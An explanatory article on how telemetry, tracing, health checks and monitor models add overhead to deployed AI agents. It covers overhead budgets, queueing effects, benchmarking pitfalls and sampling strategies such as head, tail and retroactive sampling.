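# When monitoring degrades the AI systems it watches

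## How observing a running AI system can change it

Companies that run AI systems also run software to monitor them. As an assistant answers customers, writes code or books travel, it sends out records of which requests arrived, how long each step took, what text the model produced and which actions failed. Engineers call these records telemetry. Many operators also use a monitor model, a model or classifier that checks another model's inputs, outputs or actions and flags the bad ones.

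Monitoring takes computing time, memory and network capacity, usually on the same machines as the AI system. It can slow the system, change the text that goes into the model, or take the whole service down. Computer scientists have studied a version of this problem since the 1980s. They call it the "probe effect", an unintended change in a system's behaviour caused by measuring it.

### One request, from gateway to answer

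One example is a customer-service agent, a language model that can call software tools. A customer asks it where order 1182 is and whether the shop will refund the shipping fee.

The request first reaches a gateway, a server that checks the customer's login, enforces usage limits and passes the request to the agent program. The gateway writes a log line (a timestamped record of one event) and updates its metrics, which are numbers reported at regular intervals, such as requests per second. It also gives the request an identifier, which every later component puts on its own records. Engineers can then join those records into a trace, the record of one request across all components. A trace consists of spans, each of which is one timed step.

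The agent program now builds a prompt from the operator's instructions, the tool descriptions and the customer's message. It sends the prompt to the inference engine, the software that runs the model on GPUs (the processors that do the model's arithmetic). The engine processes the whole prompt, then generates the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The time to first token is the delay between the request arriving and the first token of the reply, and it largely determines how slow the system seems to a waiting customer.

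Two of the engine's optimizations matter a great deal for monitoring. The first is batching. Each pass has to read the model's weights from GPU memory anyway, so the engine computes the next token for many requests in a single pass. A stall in the loop that runs the batch therefore delays every request in it, including those from unrelated users. The second is the prefix cache, which stores results for the opening part of a prompt. If the next prompt begins with the same 3,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, the engine can skip recomputing them. But the stored results for each token depend on every token before it, so reuse stops at the first token that differs.

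For order 1182, the model's first output is a tool call, a structured request to look up the order. The agent program runs the lookup, appends the result to the prompt and calls the engine again. The model then calls the refund tool, and only the third pass through the engine produces an answer, which travels back through the gateway. Monitoring can attach at every stage:

| Stage | What commonly attaches there |
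|---|---|
| Gateway | Log lines, request and error counts, the first span of the trace, sometimes a monitor model for incoming messages |
| Agent program | A span for each model call and tool call, logs of prompts and replies |
| Inference engine | Metrics for queue length, batch size, cache use, GPU memory and time to first token; health checks |
| Tool calls | Spans, error logs, sometimes a monitor model that approves or refuses the action |
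| Answer | A monitor model that checks the reply, before or after the customer gets it |

A health check is a small test request that the hosting platform sends every few seconds to find out whether a server still works. After several failures, the platform stops sending traffic to that server or restarts it.

How much a monitor slows a system depends largely on whether it runs on the critical path, the steps that must finish before the user gets an answer. Suppose the gateway takes 10 milliseconds, each of the three model calls 600 and each of the two tool calls 150, for a total of 2,110 milliseconds. A monitor model that needs 300 milliseconds to approve each tool call adds 600 milliseconds, or 28%. If the same monitor reviews the conversation after the user has the answer, it adds no delay, but it still uses a GPU and can no longer stop a tool call such as a refund.

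### The probe effect and the heisenbug

The name "probe effect" comes from work on concurrent programs, in which several tasks run at once and share data. Huselius (2002), in *Debugging Parallel Systems*, a survey of the field, credits Jason Gait's 1986 paper "A Probe Effect in Concurrent Programs" with coining it. The term is slightly older, since Gait (1985) listed the probe effect as a principal concern in *A debugger for concurrent programs*. Gait meant that a debugger might mask the synchronisation errors a programmer was looking for. Gait planted such errors in test programs, where the effect did not interfere with finding them. LeDoux and Parker described the same phenomenon in 1985 and called it Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, and Huselius leaves open who thought of it first.

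Programmers already had a joke word for the result. A heisenbug is a bug that disappears or changes when someone tries to study it. (The physics is loose, since the uncertainty principle and disturbance by observation are different things, but the word stuck.)

A single log line can change how an AI system behaves. Suppose an agent program uses two threads, which are sequences of instructions that run side by side. Thread A fetches a customer's order record and writes it into shared memory. Thread B reads that memory and builds the next prompt, but the programmer forgot to make B wait for A. If a log line slows A enough that B reads the memory first, the prompt goes out without the order record, and the model may well make up a delivery date.

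Suppose A writes the order record at 5 milliseconds but B looks for it at 4, so the customer gets a wrong answer. An engineer adds a log line to B just before the read. Writing the log line takes 2 milliseconds, so B now reads at 6, when the record is there. The engineer finds nothing wrong and deletes the log line, and the wrong answers come back. A log line can just as easily cause the error. If A normally writes at 4 milliseconds and B reads at 5, the program works, but a 2-millisecond log line in A before the write delays it to 6, after B has already read.

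Real timings vary from run to run, so the log line changes the probability of failure. Let D be the time of B's read minus the time of A's write. The program fails when D is negative. If D is spread evenly between −1 and 9 milliseconds, one run in ten fails. A 1-millisecond log line in B moves the range to 0 to 10, and the failures stop. The same line in A moves the range to −2 to 8, and the failure rate doubles to one in five. Adding the line to both threads leaves D unchanged.

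Monitoring adds overhead, meaning extra time, computing or money. *Tracing and its observer effect on concurrency* reports that in Java-type programs, how evenly this overhead is spread matters as well as how much of it there is. Uneven overhead can reorder tasks, and under some conditions the reordering could even lead to deadlock, where tasks wait for each other forever.

When several threads print log lines to one console, they may have to take turns, and *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems* (2021) warns that this can synchronise them by accident. A worse case, which Huselius finds the most intriguing, is when a probe removes one error but introduces another, and the programmer then fixes the wrong bug.

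Testers have also used this effect to find bugs. Ben-Asher, Eytani and colleagues study "noise makers", tools that force extra switches between threads to make hidden bugs more likely to appear. The textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) recommends adding delay to code where threads might race. It also argues for very lightweight tracing, because tracing can easily make a bug rarer.

### How large the disturbance gets

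Observing a running system can slow it by anywhere from nothing measurable to a factor of a thousand. Watson (2022), in *Kernels and Tracing*, demonstrates this with DTrace, a tool that inserts probes into a running operating system. The test program copied 10 megabytes of zeros and discarded them, a task Watson chose because it makes overhead look bad. Without probes, it averaged 0.21 seconds over 11 runs.

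| What DTrace recorded | Added run time |
|---|---|
| Count of memory allocations | No provable difference |
| Count of lock operations | 109% |
| The same count, for the copying program only | 168% |
| Call stack at each lock operation | 602% |

The first two rows differ because there were only 6 allocations but about 170,000 lock operations. Surprisingly, the third row shows that narrowing the count to one program increased the overhead, presumably because the probe then had to compare the program's name at every lock. A filter can therefore reduce the amount of data stored without reducing the overhead. Because overhead grows with the number of events recorded, one span per model call adds little, while one log line per token means hundreds of writes for a single reply.

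Malony, Reed and Wijshoff (1992) report the upper end of the range in *Performance measurement intrusion and perturbation analysis*. They traced programs on the Alliant FX/80, a parallel computer of the time, and found that complete tracing could disturb run times by more than three orders of magnitude. Their models of the disturbance cut the error in run time to below 20% while keeping the detail of the traces. These corrections help estimate how fast a program would have run without tracing, but they do not shorten the delay for customers of a live service.

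Modern tools seem to disturb ordinary software much less. In *On the Effect of Instrumentation on Test Flakiness*, Rasheed, Dietrich and Tahir (2023) looked for flaky tests, which pass in some runs and fail in others although the code is the same. They ran the tests of nine open-source Java programs 20 times without instrumentation and 20 times with each of five common tools. Instrumentation rarely changed the outcome. One program, CorfuDB, had 15 flaky tests without tools and between 10 and 75 with them, with no consistent increase or decrease.

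None of these experiments involved an AI model. They establish the mechanism and show that the size of the effect depends on what a probe touches and how often. An operator cannot use them to predict how much overhead tracing will add on a GPU server. The Java result is especially weak reassurance because it rests on whether tests passed or failed, and users of an AI service also notice late answers.

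### Four ways monitoring does harm

For a deployed AI system the damage arrives by four routes.

1. Monitoring adds steps to the critical path. If a monitor model must approve the full reply before the customer gets the first word, a 300-millisecond time to first token turns into a wait of several seconds.

2. Monitoring uses resources that the system also needs, such as processor time, GPU memory, disk, network connections or the control software of a cluster. One of the Java programs that Rasheed and colleagues tested failed simply because OpenTelemetry, a widely used telemetry toolkit, needed the same network port. The same kind of competition can be far more costly, as in December 2024, when a new telemetry service overloaded OpenAI's clusters and took ChatGPT down.

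3. Monitoring alters the model's input. A request identifier in the first line of every prompt makes each prompt different from the start, so the prefix cache never matches.

4. Monitoring triggers an action, such as a block or a restart. A health check times out on a server that is busy but working, the platform restarts the server, and its traffic lands on the remaining servers, which then start to fail their own checks.

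Gait was concerned with timing, and the first two routes are close to that. Altering the input is more specific to language models, where a few extra characters can change the content of an answer as well as its speed. The harm from a needless restart comes from how the operator's automation responded to the measurement. The measurement itself may have disturbed nothing, so this is hardly a probe effect. The same is true when a monitor model blocks a harmless refund.

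One route can also trigger another. A log write that blocks on a full disk can delay the reply to a health check, and the platform then restarts a server that was working apart from its logging.

### Why removing the monitoring is not the obvious remedy

An AI system can fail without any of the usual signs of a software failure. If a reply cites a refund policy the shop does not have, it is still well formed and on time, and the gateway's metrics count it as a success. Only a record of the content, or a check on it, will reveal the mistake. Traces show which of three model calls was slow. Logs let an operator reconstruct what an agent did to a customer's account, and a monitor model that checks tool calls may block an action before the agent takes it. Without health checks, a server that has hung keeps receiving customers' requests.

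*Performance observability* (Malony, 1990) describes a trade-off that still applies. Collecting too little data makes analysis difficult, and collecting too much disturbs the system under study. The paper was about supercomputers, where the goal was speed. With an agent that can issue refunds or delete files, too little data also means that nobody notices the damage.

Removing monitoring code also changes a system. Huselius points out that deleting code shifts timing, just as adding it does, because it frees resources for tasks that would otherwise have had to wait. The survey gives two exceptions, and in both the freed time goes to the idle task, which runs when there is nothing else to do. A busy inference engine has little idle time, so the next batch uses the freed time instead. An operator who tests an agent with detailed logging on and then switches that logging off for launch is therefore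 running an untested configuration.

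## Setting an overhead budget and measuring against it

An operator who keeps monitoring on has to decide how much harm to the system to accept in return. An overhead budget expresses that decision as a numerical limit. The operator should set the limit before measuring, because almost any result looks tolerable afterwards. The limit should also cover all monitoring tools combined. Ten teams could each reasonably add a tool that slows the system by 1%, and together the tools would slow it by more than 10%.

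Vendors cannot supply the overhead figures for a budget. OpenTelemetry's *Performance* is the toolkit's guide to its Java tracing agent, a component that loads into a program and records its calls (not an AI agent). According to the guide, no single overhead estimate is possible because machines, settings and workloads differ too much, so it advises measuring overhead in one's own deployment.

### Six limits

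The customer-service agent from the previous section took 2,110 milliseconds for a typical request. A budget for it could look like this, with invented numbers:

| Quantity | Limit on the change | What the limit catches |
|---|---|---|
| Median latency | +40 ms | A steady delay for every customer |
| Tail latency (the slowest 1% of requests) | +200 ms | Occasional stalls, such as a full log buffer |
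| Throughput per server | −3% | Lost capacity at busy hours |
| Memory | +500 MB, no growth over a day, nothing on the GPU | Leaks, and less room for batches and the prefix cache |
| Cost per request | +2%, including storage and monitor models | Spending that leaves latency untouched |
| Task success | −1 percentage point | Altered prompts and wrongly blocked tool calls |

Task success needs tests of its own, which a later section describes. The other five are ordinary performance measurements.

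The table omits average latency because it can hide serious harm. Suppose monitoring adds nothing to 98 requests in 100 and three seconds to the other two. The average rises by 60 milliseconds, less than 3%, and the median doesn't change. But the 99th percentile, the delay that only the slowest 1% of requests exceed, rises by about three seconds. Elastic's *Overhead and performance tuning*, the documentation of another tracing agent, also says that a low average means nothing if 1% of requests are very slow. It lists two main causes of such spikes, garbage collection (pauses in which a program reclaims unused memory) and locks that several threads try to acquire at once.

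A drop in throughput can also understate overhead. In *Systems Benchmarking Crimes*, a list of errors compiled from years of reviewing papers, Heiser objects to calling a 10% drop in throughput "10% overhead". If the processor was 60% busy before the change and 100% busy after it, each unit of work now takes 1.0/0.9 units of processor time instead of 0.6/1.0, an increase of 85%. Throughput fell by only 10% because spare capacity absorbed most of the extra work. Heiser also calls it cheating to move work to a "free" processor core and leave that core out of the total. For the same reason, the compute used per request should include a monitor model running on a spare GPU.

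### Why 5% more work can double the wait

The harm from a given overhead depends heavily on how busy the system already is. The simplest model of this has one server that handles one request at a time, in order of arrival. Requests arrive at random, independently of each other, at a constant average rate. Service times are also random, with an exponential distribution (many short ones and a few long ones). The queue can grow without limit, and nobody gives up waiting. Under these assumptions the mean response time, including the wait, is

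R = S / (1 − u)

where S is the mean service time and u is the utilisation, the share of time the server is busy. At 90% utilisation, R is 10 service times.

Now monitoring adds 5% to the work for each request, so the service time becomes 1.05 S. Requests arrive at the same rate as before, so utilisation also rises by 5%, from 0.90 to 0.945. The new response time is 1.05 S / 0.055, or about 19.1 times the original service time.

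| Utilisation before | Response time before | With 5% more work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 5 | 6.6 |
| 90% | 10 | 19.1 |
| 95% | 20 | 420 |

In this model the 99th percentile is about 4.6 times the mean, so at 90% utilisation the extra 5% raises it from 46 service times to 88. Above roughly 95.2% utilisation, the extra 5% pushes the server past its capacity and the queue never stops growing.

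An operator who anticipates the extra wait can avoid it with a small increase in capacity. At 90% utilisation, about 6% more servers bring the mean response time back to 10.

The table's queue model cannot forecast the delay on a GPU server, because an inference engine works on many requests at once, its speed depends on the batch size, and real traffic comes in bursts. The shape of the curve still applies, however: delay is nearly flat at low load and rises very steeply close to saturation. A latency budget should therefore specify the load at which it applies, preferably the load of the busiest hour.

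### One slow call in a hundred

AI agents make tail latency more important because one task can involve many calls. If each call independently has a 1% chance of being slow, a task of 100 calls has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of including at least one slow call.

The order-1182 request makes only three model calls, so about 3% of such requests include a slow one. A coding agent that works for an hour may well make a hundred calls. To keep 99% of its tasks free of slow calls, the operator would have to reduce the rate of slow calls to about one in 10,000.

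The assumption that slow calls are independent is a strong one. If an overloaded server slows every call in a task, fewer tasks are affected but each is delayed more, even though the average is still one slow call per task. Percentiles for single calls don't show this clustering, so an operator should measure the latency of whole tasks as well.

### Four configurations to compare

A test that only compares "monitoring on" with "monitoring off" gives the total overhead but no hint of where it arises. Four configurations give more:

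1. No instrumentation at all.
2. Instrumentation present but switched off.
3. Instrumentation on, with nothing exported: the program creates records and then discards them.
4. Everything on, including export to wherever the records normally go.

The difference between 1 and 2 is the overhead of just having the code present, between 2 and 3 the overhead of creating records, and between 3 and 4 the overhead of sending them. These overheads may not add up exactly because the parts of a tracing tool can affect each other.

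The latency figures should come from the machine that sends the test requests, because the first configuration has no telemetry and traces can distort proportions. Watson warns that input and output can seem faster relative to computation under tracing, because the probes slow the computation. *Taming Performance Variability caused by Client-Side Hardware Configuration* (2024) points out that the sending machine's settings can also affect the accuracy of the results, so the machine and its settings should stay the same throughout. The machine should send requests on a fixed schedule. If it waits for each answer before sending the next request, it slows down whenever the server does, and the queue that the test should reveal never forms.

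OpenTelemetry recommends load testing in a setup that resembles production, with a warm-up phase and a large number of requests. It also advises including errors at their normal rate, typically 2% to 10%. Failures often trigger extra logging, so leaving them out can understate the overhead. For an AI agent, the test prompts should have realistic lengths and share their opening text as often as real ones do, or the prefix cache will behave differently than it does in production.

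### What seven tracing agents cost

Reichelt, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Overhead of Distributed Tracing Agents*, made a staged comparison of this kind for seven Java tracing agents. Their test program consists of a method that calls itself until ten calls are nested, and does almost nothing else. For each configuration they started the program ten times and ran it two million times per start, so that it could warm up and settle. Without instrumentation, the ten nested calls took 64 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) on a desktop processor. Five of the agents gave these results, in nanoseconds:

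| Tracing agent | Present but off | On, no export | Fully on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kieker | 70 | 668 | 1,553 |
| OpenTelemetry | – | 2,205 | 3,621 |
| Elastic APM | 151 | – | 4,286 |
| SkyWalking | 65 | – | 4,602 |
| inspectIT | 1,133 | 6,846 | 7,030 |

Sending the records accounts for more than half of Kieker's overhead but less than 3% of inspectIT's. Faster storage would therefore barely reduce inspectIT's overhead, which is high even when the tool is off. Most of OpenTelemetry's overhead also arises before export. Reichelt and colleagues traced much of it to the agent building a table of attributes and copying a list of context data for every call, and they consider part of this work avoidable.

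The researchers then varied the depth from 2 to 128 calls. Time grew almost linearly, by 134 nanoseconds per call for Kieker, 315 for OpenTelemetry and 657 for inspectIT. Pinpoint had the lowest figure, 93 nanoseconds, and Scouter's was also low, but both tools were losing records. In test runs of 100,000 calls, Scouter displayed only 30% to 40% of them. A larger buffer raised that to 99% but increased run time by about 3,500%. Reichelt and colleagues could not find out why Pinpoint lost data, even after talking to its developers. An overhead test should therefore count the records that arrive, because a tool that drops most of them can appear to have low overhead.

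They also repeated the measurements on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, and describe the ranking as consistent across the two machines. That is true of the agents with the lowest and highest overhead, but Elastic APM came third on the desktop processor and fifth on the Raspberry Pi. A ranking from someone else's hardware is therefore a weak basis for choosing between tools with similar overhead.

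OpenTelemetry made the test program 56 times slower, but that program did almost no work. At 315 nanoseconds per span, the five spans for order 1182's model and tool calls add less than 2 microseconds to its 2,110 milliseconds. If tracing visibly slows an AI agent like this one, the cause is probably something this benchmark leaves out, such as copying long prompts into spans or waiting for a slow disk. Reichelt and colleagues caution that their figures may not hold for long-running or highly concurrent systems.

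### Run order and repeats

If an operator tests a system without tracing in the morning and with tracing in the afternoon, any difference in the results could come from the tracing, a warmer machine room or other jobs on the network. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends running all configurations in random order under each set of conditions, then comparing them within each set.

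The order in which benchmarks run can greatly affect their results. In *Avoiding the Ordering Trap in Systems Performance Measurement*, Duplyakin, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) collected nearly 2.3 million measurements from more than 1,700 servers over nine months. They ran the same benchmarks in a fixed order and in random orders, and restarted the server before each series. Order shifted some results by 50% or more, and could have changed the conclusion in 72% of cases. Few researchers seem to take precautions, as only four of the 56 recent systems papers the team examined stated the order of their experiments.

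An inference engine's prefix cache can easily distort a measurement of tracing overhead. If the operator replays the same thousand prompts first without tracing and then with it, many of them will already be in the cache for the second run, so tracing will appear to speed the system up.

Shuffling alone does not always fix this. *The Right Call for Software Benchmarking* (2026) shows that small blocks of fixed size, such as pairs, can stay biased no matter how often they are repeated, if one run affects the next. For example, suppose each pair contains one traced and one untraced run in random order, and each traced run leaves a backlog of disk writes. The second run in a pair always follows the other kind, and the first does so half the time. Untraced runs therefore follow a traced one in three cases out of four, while traced runs do so in only one out of four. The backlog mostly slows the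 untraced runs, so the measured overhead is smaller than the true overhead. The safest remedy is to restart the engine, empty the caches, let pending writes finish and repeat the same warm-up before every run.

Restarting for every run also makes the repeats more informative. *Quantifying Performance Changes with Effect Size Confidence Intervals* (2020) argues that an experiment has to repeat every step that introduces randomness, including steps before the benchmark runs. If a server happens to start with a bad memory layout, that layout affects every request to it, so ten starts with a thousand requests each can reveal more than one start with a million.

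Watson's DTrace exercise found that counting memory allocations made no provable difference to run time. The average was 2.2% higher with counting, over 11 runs of each kind, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5% to +4.9%. The data are therefore compatible with no overhead, but also with an overhead above a 3% budget. About 70 runs of each kind would have narrowed the margin to one percentage point either way, if the timer was precise enough. It counted in steps of 0.01 seconds, each 5% of the run time.

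A monitoring tool should pass the overhead budget only if the upper end of the confidence interval for its overhead is below the limit. If an operator instead passes any tool that shows "no significant difference", a tool is more likely to pass when it is tested carelessly with few runs. The large effects in the exercise, which reached 627%, were clear without this precaution.

### When an irrelevant detail decides the result

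Repeating a measurement reduces random variation, but it cannot remove a bias that is the same in every run. In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) tested whether a compiler's O3 optimization setting makes programs faster than the lower O2 setting. They ran 12 standard benchmark programs and varied the length of an environment variable, a setting that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. None of the programs used this variable, so its length should not have affected the results.

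For one program, lbm, the measured effect ranged from a 12% slowdown to a 9% speedup, depending only on the length of an environment variable. Each result was reproducible, with narrow confidence intervals. The operating system loads environment variables into memory just before the program's working data, so a longer variable moves that data to different addresses, and the processor handles some addresses faster than others. Changing the order in which a build tool joined the program's files had similar effects.

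Comparing runs with monitoring on and off can lead to the same error, as an earlier report from the same group shows. In *Observer Effect and Measurement Bias in Performance Analysis*, Mytkowicz, Sweeney and colleagues (2008) measured how run time changed as they collected more readings from the processor's built-in counters. For a video encoder, the ratio of run times varied by as much as 0.20, with no clear trend. The variation came from the tool's environment variables, not from collecting more readings. These variables held the list of readings to collect, so a longer list took up more memory. When the researchers padded the variables to a constant length, the variation disappeared.

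OpenTelemetry's Java agent also accepts environment variables as switches. It is unknown whether their length matters on a GPU server, and the effect is probably tiny next to a 600-millisecond model call, but padding is easy. Larger accidental differences are common. For example, the traced servers may be newer, run a later software version, or sit closer to the database.

Mytkowicz and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to vary the irrelevant details on purpose. They tested one program in 484 setups, combining 22 file orders with 22 environment sizes, and measured a speedup of 0.7%, give or take 0.3 points. The other is to change the suspected cause and see whether the effect goes away, as they did with the padding. For a monitored AI system, an operator could swap the traced and untraced configurations between the two groups of servers. If the same servers are still slower after the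 swap, tracing was not the cause.

Such variation averages out only if the setup changes from run to run, and in most tests the setup stays fixed. Many researchers have nonetheless treated the variation as noise that averages out, according to *Inference of Component Effect on System Performance* (2026).

### What a test on a small, idle system cannot show

Even a careful test can miss most of the harm if the test system is too small or too lightly loaded. At 50% utilisation in the queueing model, 5% more work increases response time by about a tenth. An operator who measures that and assumes the same at 90% will underestimate the increase by a factor of about nine. Heiser describes a database whose throughput grew almost in proportion to the number of clients, up to 32, which was also the number of cores in the machine. With more clients than cores, which is normal for a busy database, it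 scaled very badly.

Buffers behave similarly. All the tracing agents whose workings Reichelt and colleagues analysed put records into fixed-size queues, which can overflow if records arrive faster than the agent sends them. A queue that never fills in a five-minute test at low load may fill over a busy afternoon, and then the agent has to drop records or make the program wait.

Some overhead also grows with the number of servers. Suppose the monitoring software on each server regularly requests the status of every server from a central service. Ten servers produce 100 status entries per round, and a thousand servers produce a million. Adding up the overhead measured on each server would not reveal this load, because it falls on the central service. OpenAI missed a load of this kind when it tested the telemetry service that took ChatGPT down in December 2024.

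Finally, short tests miss rare events. If monitoring stalls one request in 10,000, a test with 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of containing no stalls. A service that handles a million requests a day will have about 100 stalls a day.

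## Choosing what to trace and log, and how to write it

An operator whose tracing exceeds the overhead budget can record fewer requests or store less about each one. How a program sends its records to the log store can matter even more, because a request that waits for a stalled store may be delayed for minutes.

### From a new span to a stored trace

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefit of Hindsight*, describe the route that trace data takes in a typical tracing tool. For order 1182 it would look like this:

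1. The gateway gives the request a trace identifier and a flag that marks whether to record it.
2. The gateway sends both along with the request, and each later component passes them on.
3. For a request marked for recording, the agent program opens a span before each model or tool call and closes it afterwards. It notes the times and adds details such as the model's name, the number of tokens or the whole prompt.
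4. The program puts the finished span in a queue in its own memory.
5. A background thread converts the queued spans into a format for sending and exports them to a collector, a separate server that gathers trace data.
6. The collector joins the spans that share an identifier and stores them as one trace.

The request has to wait for steps 1 to 4. Step 5 runs in the background but still uses the program's processor time and network capacity. Step 6 usually runs on other machines, so it costs money but doesn't slow the request.

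Creating a span takes little time. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) reports that in Google's tracing system, creating and closing a span took 204 nanoseconds for the first span of a trace and 176 for later ones, and adding a short text note took 40. Writing to disk was the slowest operation, so Dapper combined several writes into one and did the writing in the background.

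The amount of text in a span matters more. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, recording 2 kilobytes took less than 200 nanoseconds, because the program only copied data within memory. Turning a long prompt into readable text can be far slower. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests to many companies' models. Its *Latency Overhead Troubleshooting* warns that debug logging can take 2 to 5 seconds for a request of 2 megabytes or more. That is roughly a millisecond per kilobyte, about ten thousand times as long as the copying took.

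This formatting runs on LiteLLM's event loop, a single thread that handles all current requests in turn, so other users' requests wait too. LiteLLM advises against debug logging in production. When it sends records to outside logging tools, it replaces long encoded images and files with a note of their size.

A gateway's own logs can miss such delays. LiteLLM starts its timer when it begins to handle a request. If the request first waits 10 seconds for the event loop and then takes another 10 to process, the log shows 10 seconds, although the user waited 20. A timer on the load balancer, which distributes requests among gateways, captures the full delay.

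### Which requests to keep

The flag in step 1 allows head sampling, in which the tool picks requests at random as they arrive. Head sampling saves work at every later step. Jaeger, a common open-source tracing tool, records one request in 1,000 by default, and some production systems record only one in 100,000.

The drawback is that nobody knows at that point which requests will go wrong. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and one in 10,000 ends in a wrong refund. That makes 100 wrong refunds a day, but Jaeger's default would trace only about one every ten days.

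Tail sampling postpones the choice until the request has ended. Every component records and exports everything, and the collectors keep only the traces that contain an error or took unusually long. This saves storage but not the work of recording and exporting. The collectors take in 100 times as much data as they would with a 1% head sample.

Zhang and colleagues proposed a third method, retroactive sampling, and built a system called Hindsight to test it. Each machine writes trace data for every request into a fixed area of memory and, when space runs low, overwrites data from the least recently active requests. The data stays on the machine until a program detects a symptom, such as an error or a long delay, and fires a trigger. A coordinator then collects the rest of the trace by following "breadcrumbs", the addresses of the other machines that handled the request.

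The comparison used a test system of 93 services, modelled on production traces from the Chinese company Alibaba. A random 1% of requests were marked as worth keeping.

| Method | Loss of peak throughput | Marked requests with a complete trace | Highest network use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head sampling at 1% | About none | About 1% | 1.4 MB/s |
| Tail sampling, background export | 14% | About 100% at 1,000 requests/s, 28% at 3,000 | 78 MB/s |
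| Tail sampling, blocking export | 42% | About 78% at 6,000 requests/s, then falling | 72 MB/s |
| Hindsight | Under 3.5% | 99–100% | 2.6 MB/s |

At peak load, tail sampling with background export captured even fewer of the marked requests than head sampling did. The collector could not keep up, so the queues filled and each service dropped the data that did not fit. Incomplete traces are of little use, and losing even 1% of spans at random would leave most 100-span traces incomplete. Hindsight computes a priority from the trace identifier, so overloaded machines all drop the same traces.

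The comparison favours Hindsight in one respect, because the program fired the trigger as soon as the request ended. When the researchers delayed the trigger, the data was sometimes already gone. With 100 megabytes of memory per machine, Hindsight still captured over 90% of traces after a delay of up to 3 seconds, but under 20% after 6.4 seconds. They estimate that the default of 1 gigabyte holds about a minute of data.

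An AI agent's task can take much longer than a minute. In *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded eight agent applications with XPerf, a tool that replays such recordings to test inference engines. One application, Open Deep Research, searches the web and writes a report, and only 17% of its requests finished within 175 seconds. A machine that handled only the start of such a task might overwrite its share of the trace before the task fails.

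Tail sampling has a similar problem, since collectors typically wait only about 10 seconds for a trace's data to arrive. To cover five-minute tasks at one task per second, a collector would have to hold 300 unfinished traces. At XPerf's average of 4.6 megabytes per trace, they would take up about 1.4 gigabytes.

Both methods also depend on a symptom that software can detect. An answer that cites a made-up refund policy shows no such symptom, so neither method keeps its trace. A monitor model's verdict could trigger either method if it arrives in time, but a customer's complaint the next day comes too late. An operator should therefore also keep a small random sample of traces, which Hindsight allows.

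Sometimes the trace of a slow request isn't enough, because another request caused the delay. For example, a short question may have waited behind another user's very long prompt. If the operator samples 1% of requests independently, the chance of having both traces is one in 10,000. Hindsight can collect traces of the preceding requests too. In a test on a file system, researchers set it to save the ten previous traces whenever the queue became unusually slow, then sent a burst of ten expensive requests. Hindsight captured the traces of all ten expensive requests.

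### What sampling saved at Google

Sigelman and colleagues measured how Dapper affected a web search cluster at different sampling rates. The figures are from 2010, so they are mainly of historical interest:

| Requests traced | Change in average latency | Change in average throughput |
|---|---|---|
| All | +16.3% | −1.48% |
| 1 in 2 | +9.40% | −0.73% |
| 1 in 4 | +6.38% | −0.30% |
| 1 in 8 | +4.12% | −0.23% |
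| 1 in 16 | +2.12% | −0.08% |
| 1 in 1,024 | −0.20% | −0.06% |

The experimental error was 2.5% for latency and 0.15% for throughput. The apparent speed-up in the last row is therefore noise, and the latency increase at 1 in 16 could be too. Within this margin, the added latency is proportional to the share of requests traced.

Google first sampled traces at a rate of 1 in 1,024 everywhere. Sigelman and colleagues argue that this rate is enough for busy services, because any notable pattern that occurs once will occur thousands of times. Their argument is convincing for slow database calls, but much less so for an agent that deletes the wrong customer's files, because the operator then needs the trace of that particular task.

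Sampling 1 in 1,024 requests missed too much in services with little traffic. Google therefore began to set a target number of traces per second, so that the sampling rate rises when traffic falls. Dapper stores the rate with each trace, so analysts can correct their counts by treating a trace sampled at 1 in 500 as 500 requests.

The collector then sampled the traces a second time. It computed a number between 0 and 1 from each trace's identifier and kept the trace if the number was below a threshold. All spans of a trace share the identifier, so the collector kept or discarded traces whole. Engineers could reduce the volume for the whole company by adjusting one setting, without changing thousands of running programs. An AI operator could use the same mechanism when a new agent suddenly produces ten times as much data.

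### Why overhead ranges from 0.1% to 175%

Nõu's master's thesis, *Investigating Performance Overhead of Distributed Tracing in Microservices and Serverless Systems* (2025), found much higher overheads than Google did. In serverless functions (small programs that a hosting platform starts on demand), tracing increased latency by up to 175% for short functions but by only 6.7% for longer ones. In microservices (small services that together make up an application), it raised median latency by about 7% to 42% and reduced throughput by 19% to 80%. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, report that tracing added only 0.1% to the latency of AI agents' requests.

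The main reason for the gap is how long the requests take. If T is the duration without tracing, s the time to set up the tracing tool, n the number of spans and c the time per span, then

overhead = (s + n × c) / T

Suppose tracing adds 7 milliseconds in total. For a function that runs for 4 milliseconds, that is 175%. It is 6.7% for a function of 105 milliseconds and 0.3% for the 2,110 milliseconds of order 1182. (The 7 milliseconds and the function lengths are invented to match Nõu's percentages.)

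The setup time s matters whenever a platform starts a new copy of a function. Nõu found that setup and export caused most of the overhead, while creating the spans added relatively little. Reichelt and colleagues found that most of OpenTelemetry's overhead arose before export, but they tested Java programs that had already warmed up, so their measurements exclude setup. The share of overhead from each step may also differ between programming languages.

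How much tracing slows a system also depends on which resource is scarce. A small web service mostly needs processor time, and so does tracing, so the two compete. In the XPerf tests, generating tokens on the GPU took 60% to 98% of the request time when the system was not saturated. The agent programs and the tracer ran on CPUs, which probably had time to spare.

Tracing can slow some parts of an AI system much more than others. A few milliseconds of tracing makes little difference to a research agent that runs for minutes, but a currency converter that the agent calls as a serverless function may take more than twice as long when traced.

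On a five-minute task, the 0.1% slowdown amounts to 300 milliseconds, which would be a serious delay on a web page. A simple comparison of traced and untraced runs could hardly detect a 0.1% difference. When Wang and colleagues ran the same coding-agent workload twice, average latency was 25% lower in the second run because the agents made different choices.

### How much storage traces need

The XPerf paper also reports what tracing used besides time:

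| What Wang and colleagues measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Network traffic to export a request's trace | 5 KB/s while the request runs |
| Processor time of the tracing backend | Under 5% of one core |
| Memory of the tracing backend | 2 GB, with a 1 GB buffer for incoming traces |
| Disk writes by the tracing backend | 80 KB/s |
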